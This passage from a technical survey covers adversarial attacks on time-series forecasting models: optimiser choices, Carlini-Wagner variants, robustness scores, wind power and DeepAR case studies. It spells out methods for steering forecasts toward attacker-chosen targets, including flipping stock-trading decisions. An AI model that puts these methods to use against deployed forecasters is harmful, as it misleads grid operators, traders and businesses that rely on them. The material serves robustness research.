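A smaller step is more useful than a random start, which would give the inputs different values but leave the differences between them unchanged as long as their gradients share a sign. When all three inputs have risen by the same amount, their gradients differ in sign only if that amount lies between 0.3125 and 0.3214, and steps of 0.1 skip this range. With α = 0.01, the inputs reach 0.32 after 32 rounds and then separate, first to (0.33, 0.31, 0.31) and next to (0.34, 0.32, 0.30). There the run starts to alternate again, and the better point is about 0.013 from the target. Reducing the step to 0.001 cuts the distance to about 0.002 within another hundred rounds. A fixed step leaves an error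 of roughly its own size, so the step has to keep shrinking for the forecast to converge on the target.

Adam, an optimiser that developers commonly use to train neural networks, adjusts the steps automatically. It keeps a running average m of each input's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the input by

α · m / √v,

with a correction to both averages in the early rounds. In the first round this equals a sign step. Later, each input's step depends on how its gradient compares with its own past. In round 3 of the run above, the three gradients were 1/15, 1/20 and 1/25 of their starting values. If the attacker scaled the steps by these fractions, the inputs would move by 0.007, 0.005 and 0.004 instead of 0.1 each. The steps would be small, and they would differ. Adam also carries momentum from earlier rounds, so with its usual settings the inputs first overshoot to almost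 0.5, then swing back and settle at separate values that meet the target. Momentum alone would not remove the problem if the attacker still took the sign of the averaged gradient, as in the momentum method that *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes.

Deng and colleagues found the same difference on real forecasters. They ran targeted white-box attacks with sign steps and with Adam, using the same objective, budget and step size. The targets changed the forecast around one place and left the rest of the map unchanged. On temperature forecasts for North America, the error at the chosen place was similar, 0.41 with sign steps and 0.36 with Adam on standardised data. However, sign steps altered the input more than twice as much (0.035 against 0.015), and the error elsewhere on the map was four times as large (9.7 against 2.4). Results on three other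 variables were mostly consistent with this, although for rainfall the two methods caused almost equal errors elsewhere. Much of the extra disturbance is probably because sign steps change even inputs that hardly affect the target.

### Keeping the forecast within a range

Gradient steps do not by themselves keep a forecast within a permitted range, so for their semi-targeted attacks Heinrich and colleagues add a penalty to the loss and maximise

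L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · P(f(x + δ)), with λ = 1000.

P measures how far the forecast lies outside the range and is zero inside it. One such measure, which they also use to score the attacks, is the root mean square of the distances to the nearest bound, with values inside the range counted as zero. For example, if the range is 0.50 to 0.75 of installed capacity, a four-hour forecast of (0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.70) is outside it by 0.05 in the first and third hours, so P = √(0.005/4) ≈ 0.035.

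The weight λ has to be large so that the penalty outweighs the error gained by leaving the target range. Suppose that the true value is 0.2, the upper bound is 0.75, and both terms are squared errors. With λ = 1, raising the forecast beyond 0.75 increases the error faster than the penalty, so the attack pushes the forecast out of the range. With λ = 1000, the best forecast for the attack exceeds the bound by only about 0.0006. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the large weight affects which term sets the direction of a step but does not make the step larger.

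### Trading size against closeness

The attacks so far fix a budget and get as close to the target as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner also minimise a weighted sum,

‖δ‖ + c · ℓ(x + δ),

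where ℓ measures how far the classifier is from choosing the target class and c sets the exchange rate between the two aims. (Some versions square the norm.) As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, ℓ is zero once the classifier picks the target class, and from then on the method only shrinks the perturbation. The attacker usually finds c by repeated halving of an interval and minimises the sum with Adam. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others.

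Meng and colleagues adapted both the Carlini–Wagner method and iterated FGSM to regression in their semi-targeted attacks on brain-wave models. They set ℓ to the amount by which the output fell short of the required rise of 0.2, or to zero once the output had risen that far. On neural networks, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were 23 to 47 per cent as large as the iterated FGSM ones in the L2 norm, but took much more computation. In one test, iterated FGSM raised the average output by 0.245 and the Carlini–Wagner method raised it by almost exactly 0.2, so part of the extra size of the FGSM perturbations came from overshooting.

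In a fully targeted attack on a forecast, squared error replaces ℓ, and there is no longer a point at which the second term switches off. The first future step of the linear forecaster shows the consequence. The L2 norm of its weights is 0.68, and the attacker wants to raise it by t = 0.3. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives a shortfall of

1 / (2c · 0.68) ≈ 0.74 / c.

With c = 100 the forecast misses the target by 0.007, and with c = 10 by 0.074. With c = 1 the formula gives a shortfall larger than 0.3, so the best choice is not to attack. Under Meng and colleagues' loss, the forecast rises by exactly the required amount for any c above about 1.5. An attacker who uses squared error on a forecasting model must therefore choose c carefully or accept that the forecast will systematically miss the target.

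*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack in this way for white-box targeted attacks. It adds the perturbation's norm to the mean squared error without a separate weight, keeps PGD's clipping at ε = 0.25 and runs Adam for up to 100 steps. (The full method also adds a term based on frequencies.) Against PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a linear model, the adapted attack brought forecasts closer to the target than PGD did on all six datasets. On one dataset with readings every 15 minutes, the mean absolute distance between PatchTST's forecasts and the target was 0.358 without an attack, 0.264 after FGSM, 0.262 after PGD and 0.210 after the adapted attack.

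These figures are weaker evidence of control than they seem. The target is the true future plus 10 per cent of its absolute value, so a perfect forecast would already be close to it. Much of the improvement may come from correcting the model's ordinary errors, which an attacker could not do without knowing the future. The comparison also changes both the optimiser and the objective, and the weather model results suggest that Adam alone can make a difference.

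### What carries over from image classifiers

Forecasting models, like image classifiers, have gradients with respect to their inputs, so sign steps, Adam updates and clipping work in almost the same way on a series of wind speeds as on images. Kurakin and colleagues also clip every pixel to between 0 and 255, but standardised time series have no universal limits, so the attacker has to add physical ones, such as a minimum wind speed of zero.

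The objective differs more between classification and forecasting attacks. Classification attacks usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a class, while forecasting attacks use squared or absolute error. The target is a curve instead of a class label, and the attack is evaluated by the distance between the forecast and that curve instead of by a success rate.

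Sign steps suit classification better than forecasting, because in classification a step that is too long in the right direction does little harm. An attacker who wants the label "ostrich" loses nothing if the network becomes even more certain of it. A forecast, however, can pass its target, at which point the gradient changes sign and the next steps reverse direction. This reversal causes the alternation in the worked run.

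### The first transfer to deep forecasters

The two image-classification attacks that Mode and Hoque transferred to forecasters, without a target, were FGSM and BIM. Each of their models predicted a single value, either a household's power use from 14 hourly readings of seven variables or Google's opening share price from the previous 60 days. With ε = 0.2, the root mean squared error rose by these percentages:

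| Model | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Shares, FGSM | Shares, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| LSTM | 12.3 | 22.9 | 12.9 | 27.2 |
| GRU | 11.0 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 28.9 |

BIM increased the error more than FGSM in every case. Larger budgets added little to the error under FGSM but kept raising it under BIM. However, the attacker could not choose whether a forecast rose or fell. BIM lowered the CNN's power forecast for one hour from 2.10 to 0.37 kilowatts and raised another from 4.51 to 6.94.

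Mode and Hoque also describe the BIM inputs as closer to the original data and therefore harder to detect. Their settings help explain this, because FGSM moves each value by the full 0.2, whereas 200 steps of 0.001 reach 0.2 only if the gradient never changes sign. However, the printed algorithm adds each step to the original series, not the altered one. Taken literally, this would limit the perturbation to 0.001, which is very unlikely to have produced the reported errors.

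Later attacks still use the gradient but change other parts of the method. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes several untargeted and semi-targeted variants. One replaces squared error with absolute error and alters only the time steps that matter most to the forecast. Another trains two simple classifiers to select which input windows to attack and whether to push each forecast up or down. A third replaces the usual clipping rule with one based on how similar the altered series is to the original. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) changes the stopping rule of an untargeted PGD attack so that the loop ends when a detection statistic passes its alarm threshold.

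## Measuring success, with two wind power models as the test

A targeted attack can miss its target and still make the forecast much less accurate. Suppose a wind farm will produce 40 per cent of its capacity in each of the next eight hours. The model forecasts 50 per cent, and the attacker wants it to forecast 65. If the attack instead lowers the forecast to 10 per cent, the attacker has failed, but the forecast's error has tripled. The distance between the forecast and the target doesn't measure this damage, so Heinrich and colleagues also measure the error against the truth. They need both because the error alone doesn't show whether the attacker got the forecast they wanted.

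### Scores for damage and control

Write ŷ for the forecast without an attack, ŷ_adv for the forecast under attack, y for the true values and y_adv for the adversarial target. RMSE is the root mean squared difference between two curves. The performance robustness score (PRS) compares the error under attack with the original error:

PRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(ŷ_adv, y) / RMSE(ŷ, y)), 1 )

The deformation robustness score (DRS) compares the original distance to the target with the distance under attack:

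DRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(ŷ, y_adv) / RMSE(ŷ_adv, y_adv)), 1 )

Both run from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (robust). For a semi-targeted attack, the distance to the permitted range replaces the distance to the target. The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) combines the two:

TARS = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS)

With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. A larger β gives the DRS more weight. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) has since applied all three scores outside forecasting, to targeted attacks on sound classifiers.

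Zhang and colleagues use a single formula, the relative error deviation (RED), for both kinds of attack. With E for any error measure, it is

- targeted: RED = (E(ŷ, y_adv) − E(ŷ_adv, y_adv)) / E(ŷ, y_adv)
- untargeted: RED = (E(ŷ_adv, y) − E(ŷ, y)) / E(ŷ, y)

A high RED means a successful attack, whereas a high PRS, DRS or TARS means a robust model. For a targeted attack, a RED of 1 means the forecast matches the target exactly, 0 means its distance from the target did not change, and a negative value means it moved further away.

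The table scores three attacks on the wind farm forecast. The truth is 0.40 of capacity and the original forecast 0.50 in every hour.

| Target | Forecast under attack | Error against truth | Distance to target | PRS | DRS | TARS | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.15 → 0.55 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −2.67 |
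| 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

In the first row the error doubles, so PRS = exp(1 − 2) ≈ 0.37. The distance to the target falls to a third, so DRS = exp(1 − 3) ≈ 0.14. Their harmonic mean is 2 · 0.37 · 0.14 / (0.37 + 0.14) ≈ 0.20, and RED = (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.15 ≈ 0.67. With β = 2 the TARS would be 0.15, and with β = 0.5 it would be 0.27.

### What the scores hide

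The first two attacks have almost the same TARS, although one nearly succeeded and the other failed badly. The third has the lowest TARS, yet it made the forecast more accurate. An operator would have little reason to object to that forecast, even though the attacker controlled it. A TARS is therefore hard to interpret without its two components.

The components are not independent either, because the RMSE obeys the triangle inequality. If the original forecast has an error of 0.05 and an attack reduces its distance to the target from 0.30 to 0.10, the error of the attacked forecast must be at least 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.15, which limits the PRS to at most 0.14. When the model is accurate and the target is far from the truth, an attack that moves the forecast close to the target therefore also increases its error. The PRS adds the most information when the attack misses the target or the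 target lies near the truth.

All of these scores are ratios, so they depend on the error before the attack. An untargeted attack that raises an error from 0.01 to 0.06 has a RED of 5, while one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.30 has a RED of only 0.5, although the second forecast is far worse. Zhang and colleagues warn of this and also plot the absolute error against the perturbation budget. The effect may affect their finding that short-term forecasts are mostly more vulnerable than long-term ones because, as they point out, long-term forecasts have larger errors to begin with, which leaves less room for a relative increase. The PRS has the same weakness, since it equals exp(−RED) for an untargeted attack that raises the error.

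In a targeted attack, the starting value is the distance between the original forecast and the target, so the attacker's choice of target affects the score. When Zhang and colleagues attacked UniTS, a general-purpose forecaster, the average RED was −6.16 when they tried to change only the last quarter of a forecast and −2.61 when they tried to change the last half. The distance to the target grew to 7.16 times its starting value in the first test and 3.61 times, almost exactly half as much, in the second. If the offset was the same size in both tests, targeting twice as many steps doubled the starting distance, so the attacks ended up about equally far from their targets even though the second score looks much better for the attacker.

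Negative RED values also reflect the attacker's search more than the model. An attacker who changes nothing has a RED of 0, so one who keeps the best perturbation found can never do worse. Because a targeted RED cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, a few failures can dominate an average. For example, nine attacks at 0.9 and one at −8 average 0.01. The DRS avoids this by treating every failure as a 1, but it hides how far off the attack was.

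At the other end of the scale, the DRS flattens out. For a given error measure and a RED between 0 and 1,

DRS = exp(−RED / (1 − RED)).

An attack that closes half the distance to the target has a DRS of 0.37, and one that closes 90 per cent has a DRS of 0.0001. In a table that reports DRS to two decimal places, attacks that close 90 and 99 per cent of the distance both appear as 0.00.

The DRS for ranges can misjudge an attack when the original forecast already lies inside the attacker's range. The original forecast's distance to the range is then zero, so the formula gives exp(1), capped at 1, and the attack counts as a failure even if the forecast stays where the attacker wants it. None of the scores shows where in the output a change occurred, which matters when the attacker wants to alter a weather forecast in only one place.

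### The two wind power models

Heinrich and colleagues tested their scores on two forecasters, both with an eight-hour horizon. For the first, which predicts the output of single wind farms, they trained a separate LSTM for each of ten Australian farms, using public data from a 2014 forecasting competition, and tested it on the second half of 2013. The network takes as input the farm's output over the past 12 hours, then forecasts by rollout, using one predicted wind speed for each hour. The attacker could alter the eight wind speeds but not the power readings.

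The second model predicts onshore wind power for the whole of Germany with a ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN designed for image recognition. Its maps come from the German weather service's forecasts and have cells of 10 by 10 kilometres. Heinrich and colleagues divided the data from January 2019 to June 2021 into eight overlapping periods and trained a separate network on each. Each network had about five months of training data and three months of test data.

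The attacks were white-box and used the budget of 0.15 standard deviations and 100 PGD steps described earlier. As a baseline, the researchers also drew random Gaussian noise 100 times for each forecast and kept the most damaging draw. The results below are for models trained without adversarial training, though adding it changes the CNN's results considerably. Errors are percentages of installed capacity.

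| Untargeted attack | LSTM error | LSTM PRS | CNN error | CNN PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.90 | – | 5.24 | – |
| Random noise | 13.01 | 0.96 | 5.22 | 0.93 |
| PGD | 15.30 | 0.79 | 46.18 | 0.05 |

Noise did almost nothing to either model. PGD raised the LSTM's error by about a fifth and the CNN's almost ninefold.

Each PRS value is the average of the scores for individual forecasts, which can differ greatly from a score calculated from the average error. Noise slightly lowered the CNN's average error, but the PRS is 0.93 rather than 1 because each forecast's score is capped at 1, so forecasts that noise improved can't offset those it made worse. Under PGD, applying the formula to the average errors would give the CNN a PRS of 0.0004 instead of 0.05.

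The targeted and semi-targeted attacks produced the same contrast:

| Target or range | LSTM DRS | LSTM PRS | LSTM TARS | CNN DRS | CNN PRS | CNN TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Falling | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Constant | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0–25% of capacity | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
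| 25–50% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 50–75% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 75–100% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first four rows are targeted attacks and the last four are semi-targeted. For the LSTM, a DRS of 0.91 means the attack closes about 9 per cent of the distance to the target, so the attacker can shift the forecast slightly but cannot set it to a chosen value.

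For the CNN, at least three quarters of the targeted attacks on each curve had a TARS below 0.00000045. To score that low, an attack must either raise the error more than fifteenfold or cut the distance to the target to less than a fifteenth. The second is probably more common, because fifteen times the CNN's average error would be almost 80 per cent of capacity.

The zigzag has the lowest DRS and the highest PRS of the CNN's four targets. Once an attack reaches its target, the PRS depends only on how far that target is from the truth, so a high value here does not indicate robustness. The CNN followed the zigzag, which is more surprising because neighbouring forecast steps were hard to push in opposite directions in the earlier linear example. The German maps evidently gave the attacker enough freedom to do so.

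The gap in the DRS formula would explain the CNN's DRS of 0.59 for the lowest range more simply than partial success by the model. Germany's onshore turbines often run below a quarter of their capacity, so many original forecasts would already have been inside the range and scored 1 automatically.

The two models also started from different errors, which affects the PRS. If the LSTM had started at the CNN's 5.24 per cent and its error had risen by the same 2.4 points, its PRS would be about 0.63. If the CNN had started at the LSTM's 12.90 per cent and its error had risen by the same 40.9 points, its PRS would be about 0.04. The starting error therefore explains only a small part of the contrast between the models.

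### A physical check

The perturbation budget itself offers a check that does not depend on any score. The largest permitted change, about 0.5 metres per second, should move a turbine's output by at most 10 per cent of rated power. That limit comes from the steepest part of the power curve. Germany's turbines are rarely all on the steepest part at once, so for the national total the limit is, if anything, generous. (It ignores the shutdown of turbines in storms, which is too rare to affect the averages much.)

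The CNN far exceeded the limit. By the triangle inequality, an attack that raises the average error from 5.24 to 46.18 per cent must have moved the forecast by at least 40.9 percentage points on average, four times as much as the altered wind could change the output of real turbines. The network was responding to something in the maps other than the physical effect of wind speed on power.

The LSTM was harder to manipulate. In one example, Heinrich and colleagues raised the budget from 0.15 to 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and the forecast closely matched the target only at 3.0. This was twenty times the original budget, or about 10 metres per second by the same conversion, enough to turn a light breeze into a strong one. The altered wind speeds also often had the same shape as the resulting power forecast, so the attacker often had to feed the model a rise in wind to make it predict a rise in power.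 Heinrich and colleagues conclude that the model behaves in a physically correct way even under attack.

The example is also evidence that the LSTM's good scores don't just reflect PGD failing to find perturbations that exist, since the same search found the target once the budget was large enough. PGD could still have missed better perturbations at a budget of 0.15, but this is less likely with only eight inputs to search over.

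A physically correct response does not fully protect a model. If someone falsifies the wind forecast by several metres per second, a model that relies on it will produce a power forecast that is wrong but consistent with the falsified wind. The operator would have to compare the wind forecast with another source to notice the change.

### Does the number of inputs explain the difference?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN is vulnerable because it has so many inputs. It takes 42,500 map values per hour, while the LSTM takes 8 wind speeds. By the ε√d rule for linear models, the largest possible shift is therefore 73 times as large for the CNN.

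This is only an illustration. In the experiment, PGD raised the CNN's error by about 17 times as many points as it raised the LSTM's. There is no reason to expect a factor of 73, because the real models are not linear, their weights are not equal, and a forecast already near full capacity has little room to rise.

The noise results fit the explanation better. Under the linear explanation, noise can have an equally small effect on two models that an attack affects very differently, and the wind models show this pattern. The comparison is a little unfair to the LSTM, though. If the researchers scaled the noise so that its largest value was 0.15, as is common, a typical value would be about 0.09 for the LSTM's eight wind speeds but only about 0.035 for the other model's tens of thousands of map cells.

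Outside forecasting, the best theoretical support comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). Developers usually start training with random weights whose size shrinks as the number of inputs, d, grows, to keep signals equally strong across layers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, with such weights, the effect of an L∞ attack on many standard networks grows with √d, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether this holds after training, they enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The enlarged images contained no new information and accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability still rose with √d, although adversarial training weakened the effect.

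The proofs do not cover either wind model. An LSTM is not a feedforward network, and a ResNet's shortcut connections break one of the assumptions, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the principle to extend to such networks.

A more recent experiment used images with real detail instead of copied pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images from three collections to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 classifiers on them. They measured the smallest distortion at which 90 per cent of untargeted attacks succeed. For the most robust classifier at each size, the mean squared distortion fell between the smallest and largest images by factors of about 6, 15 and 22 in the three collections. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest,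 so the √d rule predicts a 39-fold fall. The measured falls were in the predicted direction but smaller.

Targeted attacks became easier too. At 64 pixels, forcing a chosen class took 3.5 to 3.8 times the distortion of an untargeted attack. At 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 2.3 and 2.6 in two collections but rose slightly, to 3.9, in the third. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the extra distortion needed to hit a target, relative to an untargeted attack, shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows, provided that every class occupies at least a fixed share of the input space. The proof does not apply to forecasts, because a single target curve may not occupy a fixed share of that space. It also assumes that images are spread more evenly than real ones are. The researchers leave open whether geometry, data or network design causes the measured trend.

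*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally falls as images get larger, but that under most of its attacks the trend reversed for very small images.

Evidence from forecasters is scarce. When Zhang and colleagues extended the look-back window of general-purpose forecasters from 128 to 512 steps and let an untargeted attacker alter half of the steps, the error under attack rose more than sevenfold. Under the √d rule, four times as many inputs would only double the shift, so something else must have contributed. Their attack budget may be one cause, because it grows with the variance of the window, and a longer window may well vary more.

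For the wind models, the number of inputs is only one of several differences:

- The attacker could change every input of the CNN but only 8 of the LSTM's 20, and the 12 true power readings help to anchor the LSTM's forecast. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies this factor in its own right, relating vulnerability to the share of input dimensions open to the attacker.
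- The ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights and learned from fewer than 4,000 hours of data per period. The LSTM has roughly 9,000 weights and learned from about 12,000 hours per farm.
- One model predicts a national total from maps, and the other a single farm's output from the wind at one point.

The second difference suggests an alternative explanation. Real wind maps are smooth, so neighbouring cells rise and fall together. The training data therefore contain few examples of the patchy, cell-by-cell changes an attacker can make, and a network with so many weights may respond to them almost arbitrarily. If so, more training data or a smaller network could make the forecaster more robust without removing any inputs.

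Retraining the same ResNet on coarser versions of the same maps would help separate these explanations. Merging each block of two by two cells leaves a quarter of the inputs, so under the √d rule the same budget should move the forecast about half as far. If the attacker could steer the forecast just as easily on the coarse maps, the number of inputs would not be the main cause. Testing with more inputs would also be useful in practice, because operational models often add maps of air pressure, temperature and humidity to the wind speeds. Under the same rule, using four maps instead of one would double the shift an attacker can produce.

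## Attacks on models that forecast probabilities

Both wind power models output one number per hour, so the attacker could compare the forecast with a target curve directly. A probabilistic forecaster outputs a distribution, and its users often care about more than the average. For example, a shop deciding how much to order needs to know how high demand might go. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) cites retail inventory as a decision that depends on such forecasts.

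DeepAR forecasts by rollout. At each step, it draws a random value from a bell curve and feeds that value back in as if it were a real observation, so the draw affects the bell curve for the next step. One pass through the horizon gives one possible future, and the model repeats the pass hundreds or thousands of times.

The first step follows a bell curve, but later steps generally do not, because their means and spreads depend on the values drawn before them. After a few steps there is usually no formula for the distribution, so the practical way to study it is to count or average over the sampled futures.

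### A statistic as the target

The attacker chooses a statistic χ, a rule that turns each sampled future into a number, and a target t for its average. Dang-Nhu and colleagues state the attack as

minimise the distance between E[χ(y)] and t, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is a future sampled from the forecast for the altered input x + δ. Their examples from share trading show how different the statistics can be:

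| Statistic | χ(y) | What the average gives |
|---|---|---|
| Return | price on day h ÷ latest price − 1 | expected return |
| Call option | max(0, price on day h ÷ latest price − π) | expected payoff of a right to buy at π times the latest price |
| Limit order | 1 if the price reaches π times the latest price by day h, otherwise 0 | chance that an order to sell at that price goes through |

In practice, the attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the distance to the target t, much like Carlini and Wagner's attack. It tries a range of weights and keeps the best result within the budget.

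The difficulty lies in the gradient. With squared distance, it is

2 · (E[χ(y)] − t) · ∇E[χ(y)],

and both factors are averages over random draws. The first is easy to estimate. The second is harder because a perturbation changes the distribution from which the draws come, so a number already drawn has no obvious derivative with respect to δ.

The same problem occurs in option pricing, where traders need to know how an expected payoff responds to today's price. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues survey the solutions in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). They consider it most important that an estimate is unbiased (correct on average), so that the search converges, and has low variance, so that the search can take larger steps.

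### Two estimators for one Gaussian step

In a forecast of a single future step, y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the input. Their derivatives with respect to one input value are μ′ and σ′.

Reparameterisation separates the randomness from the input. The attacker draws η from a standard bell curve, which does not depend on the input, and sets y = μ + ση. Once η is fixed, y is an ordinary function of the input, and the chain rule gives

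∇E[χ(y)] = E[χ′(y) · (μ′ + σ′η)].

The score-function estimator differentiates the probability density q instead of the draws. Since ∇q = q · ∇log q,

∇E[χ(y)] = ∫ χ(y) ∇q(y) dy = ∫ χ(y) q(y) ∇log q(y) dy = E[χ(y) · ∇log q(y)].

For the bell curve, log q(y) is −log σ − (y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. With η = (y − μ)/σ, its gradient is

∇log q(y) = (ημ′ + (η² − 1)σ′) / σ.

In either case, the attacker averages the expression in brackets over a number of draws.

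Both estimators are correct on average, but one can be much noisier than the other. Suppose the forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, changing the input shifts only the mean (μ′ = 1, σ′ = 0), and the statistic is y itself. The true gradient is then 1.

| η | y | Reparameterisation | Score function |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90 | 1 | −9 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 1 | 11 |

Reparameterisation gives the right answer from every draw. The score-function estimate from one draw is 10η + η², which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 10. With 50 draws, the standard error is 1.4 and the estimate has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

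Much of this noise comes from the size of y. Subtracting 100 from every y leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces the score-function terms to η², with a standard deviation of 1.4 per draw. The formula in Dang-Nhu and colleagues' paper doesn't include this kind of correction. Adding one would matter little for share returns, which are already close to zero, but it might have narrowed the gap for electricity consumption.

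Reparameterisation has stricter requirements. The attacker must be able to write each draw from the model's distribution as a smooth function of the input and independent noise. This is simple for Gaussian, Laplace and logistic distributions, but harder for mixtures of bell curves. The statistic must also have a useful derivative, which the limit order in the first table lacks. A tiny change in a sampled price almost never changes whether it has crossed the threshold, so every draw gives a gradient of zero.

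The score function handles thresholds without difficulty. In the example above, the chance that y exceeds 110 is 16 per cent and rises by about 2.4 percentage points per unit of μ. With 50 draws, the score function's estimate of that rate has a standard error of about a third of the rate itself. An attacker can use reparameterisation instead by replacing the threshold with a steep smooth curve, but then only the draws near 110 contribute much to the estimate.

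With reparameterisation, the attacker fixes one η for every step of a rollout and backpropagates through the whole sampled future. The score-function estimator instead adds up the log-density gradients of all the steps. Each gradient adds noise to the estimate, so the case for reparameterisation gets stronger as the horizon grows.

### Forecasts that take part of the future as given

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attack forecasts conditioned on a future observation, z. A trader might ask for the expected price in five days if the price in ten days is known, and some options exist only if the price crosses a barrier. The model samples futures as before, then weights each future yˡ by the probability wˡ of the observation given that future:

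E[χ(y) | z] ≈ Σ χ(yˡ) wˡ / Σ wˡ.

If three sampled futures have returns of 2, 0 and −1 per cent and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the conditional forecast is their weighted average, 0.8 per cent, while the unweighted average is 0.33 per cent. An attacker can change the forecast by changing the futures or the weights. Reparameterisation differentiates the whole weighted average, so it accounts for both. The score function needs the density of each future given the observation, which may require another round of sampling, so the researchers tested only reparameterisation for conditional forecasts.

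### Share trading and electricity, 2020

Dang-Nhu and colleagues ran white-box attacks on two LSTM-based forecasters:

| | Shares | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Data | S&P 500 companies, test years 1993–2000 | 370 households, September 2014 |
| Input | 241 daily prices | 168 hourly readings |
| Horizon | 10 days | 24 hours |
| Statistic | return after up to 10 days | consumption in the 18th hour |

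They measured the size of share price perturbations by the L2 norm of the relative changes, √(Σ(δᵢ/xᵢ)²). A budget of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6 per cent in one price or 0.16 per cent in each of 100 prices.

In the first share experiment, a trading rule estimated the expected return from 10,000 sampled futures and compared it with a threshold, the average true return of all shares. The decision was "buy" if the 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely above the threshold, "sell" if it lay entirely below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The attacker aimed for a return 3 percentage points above or below the threshold, but an attack only had to produce the intended decision to succeed, so the test was in effect semi-targeted. At a budget of 0.1, reparameterisation succeeded in 16 per cent more cases than the score function. When the forecast was conditioned on the price in ten days, reparameterisation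 still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

The confidence interval in this rule measures how precisely the samples estimate the mean, not how uncertain the share price is, so it shrinks as the model draws more samples. An attack that turns "uncertain" into "buy" has therefore moved the mean, but may not have changed the predicted risk.

The second experiment attacked a strategy that buys the ten shares with the highest forecast returns and sells the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, the strategy gained just under 1 per cent over ten days. A budget of 0.016 was enough to turn the gain into a loss. The attacker needed the true future return to set the target for this attack. The attacker could also alter the inputs for every share without affecting later prices, whereas manipulating prices by trading would affect them.

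The electricity forecasts needed larger perturbations. At a budget of 1.0, reparameterisation lowered the forecast by at least 20 per cent for 70 per cent of the test sequences. If the budget uses the same relative norm, it allows a change of about 7.7 per cent in every hour of the input. At 0.8, the median forecast fell by 20 per cent or rose by 15 per cent, depending on the direction of the attack. The targets were 50 per cent below and above the original forecast, so a typical attack moved the forecast less than halfway to its target. In the examples shown, the lowered forecasts stayed close to the originals for the first few hours and then fell below them.

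The attacks were slow, taking about three hours for a batch of 256 inputs on a 2018 graphics card. Each attack used 1,000 gradient steps, with 50 sampled futures per step. On the electricity data, the researchers repeated this for 18 different weights, so each altered input required 900,000 sampled futures.

The better performance of reparameterisation is consistent with the calculation for one Gaussian step. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) later used it in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* for attacks with an adversarial target on DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR for several related series. However, the comparison covers only smooth statistics. Dang-Nhu and colleagues forecast the chance that a limit order goes through, but did not report an attack on that forecast.

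### Changing the spread and not the mean

All of these attacks try to move an average. An attacker can also do harm by leaving the average where it is. Suppose a shop's demand forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the forecast is correct. The shop stocks enough to meet demand 95 per cent of the time, which takes 116 units. The table shows what happens if an attacker changes only the standard deviation in the forecast:

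| Forecast standard deviation | Units stocked | True chance of running out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 108 | 21% |
| 10 | 116 | 5% |
| 20 | 133 | 0.05% |

Halving the spread makes shortages four times as likely, and doubling it leaves the shop with 16 or 17 more units than it needs. An option trader would be affected more directly. For a call option whose strike price equals the mean forecast, the expected payoff is about 0.4σ, so doubling the spread doubles the option price calculated from the forecast.

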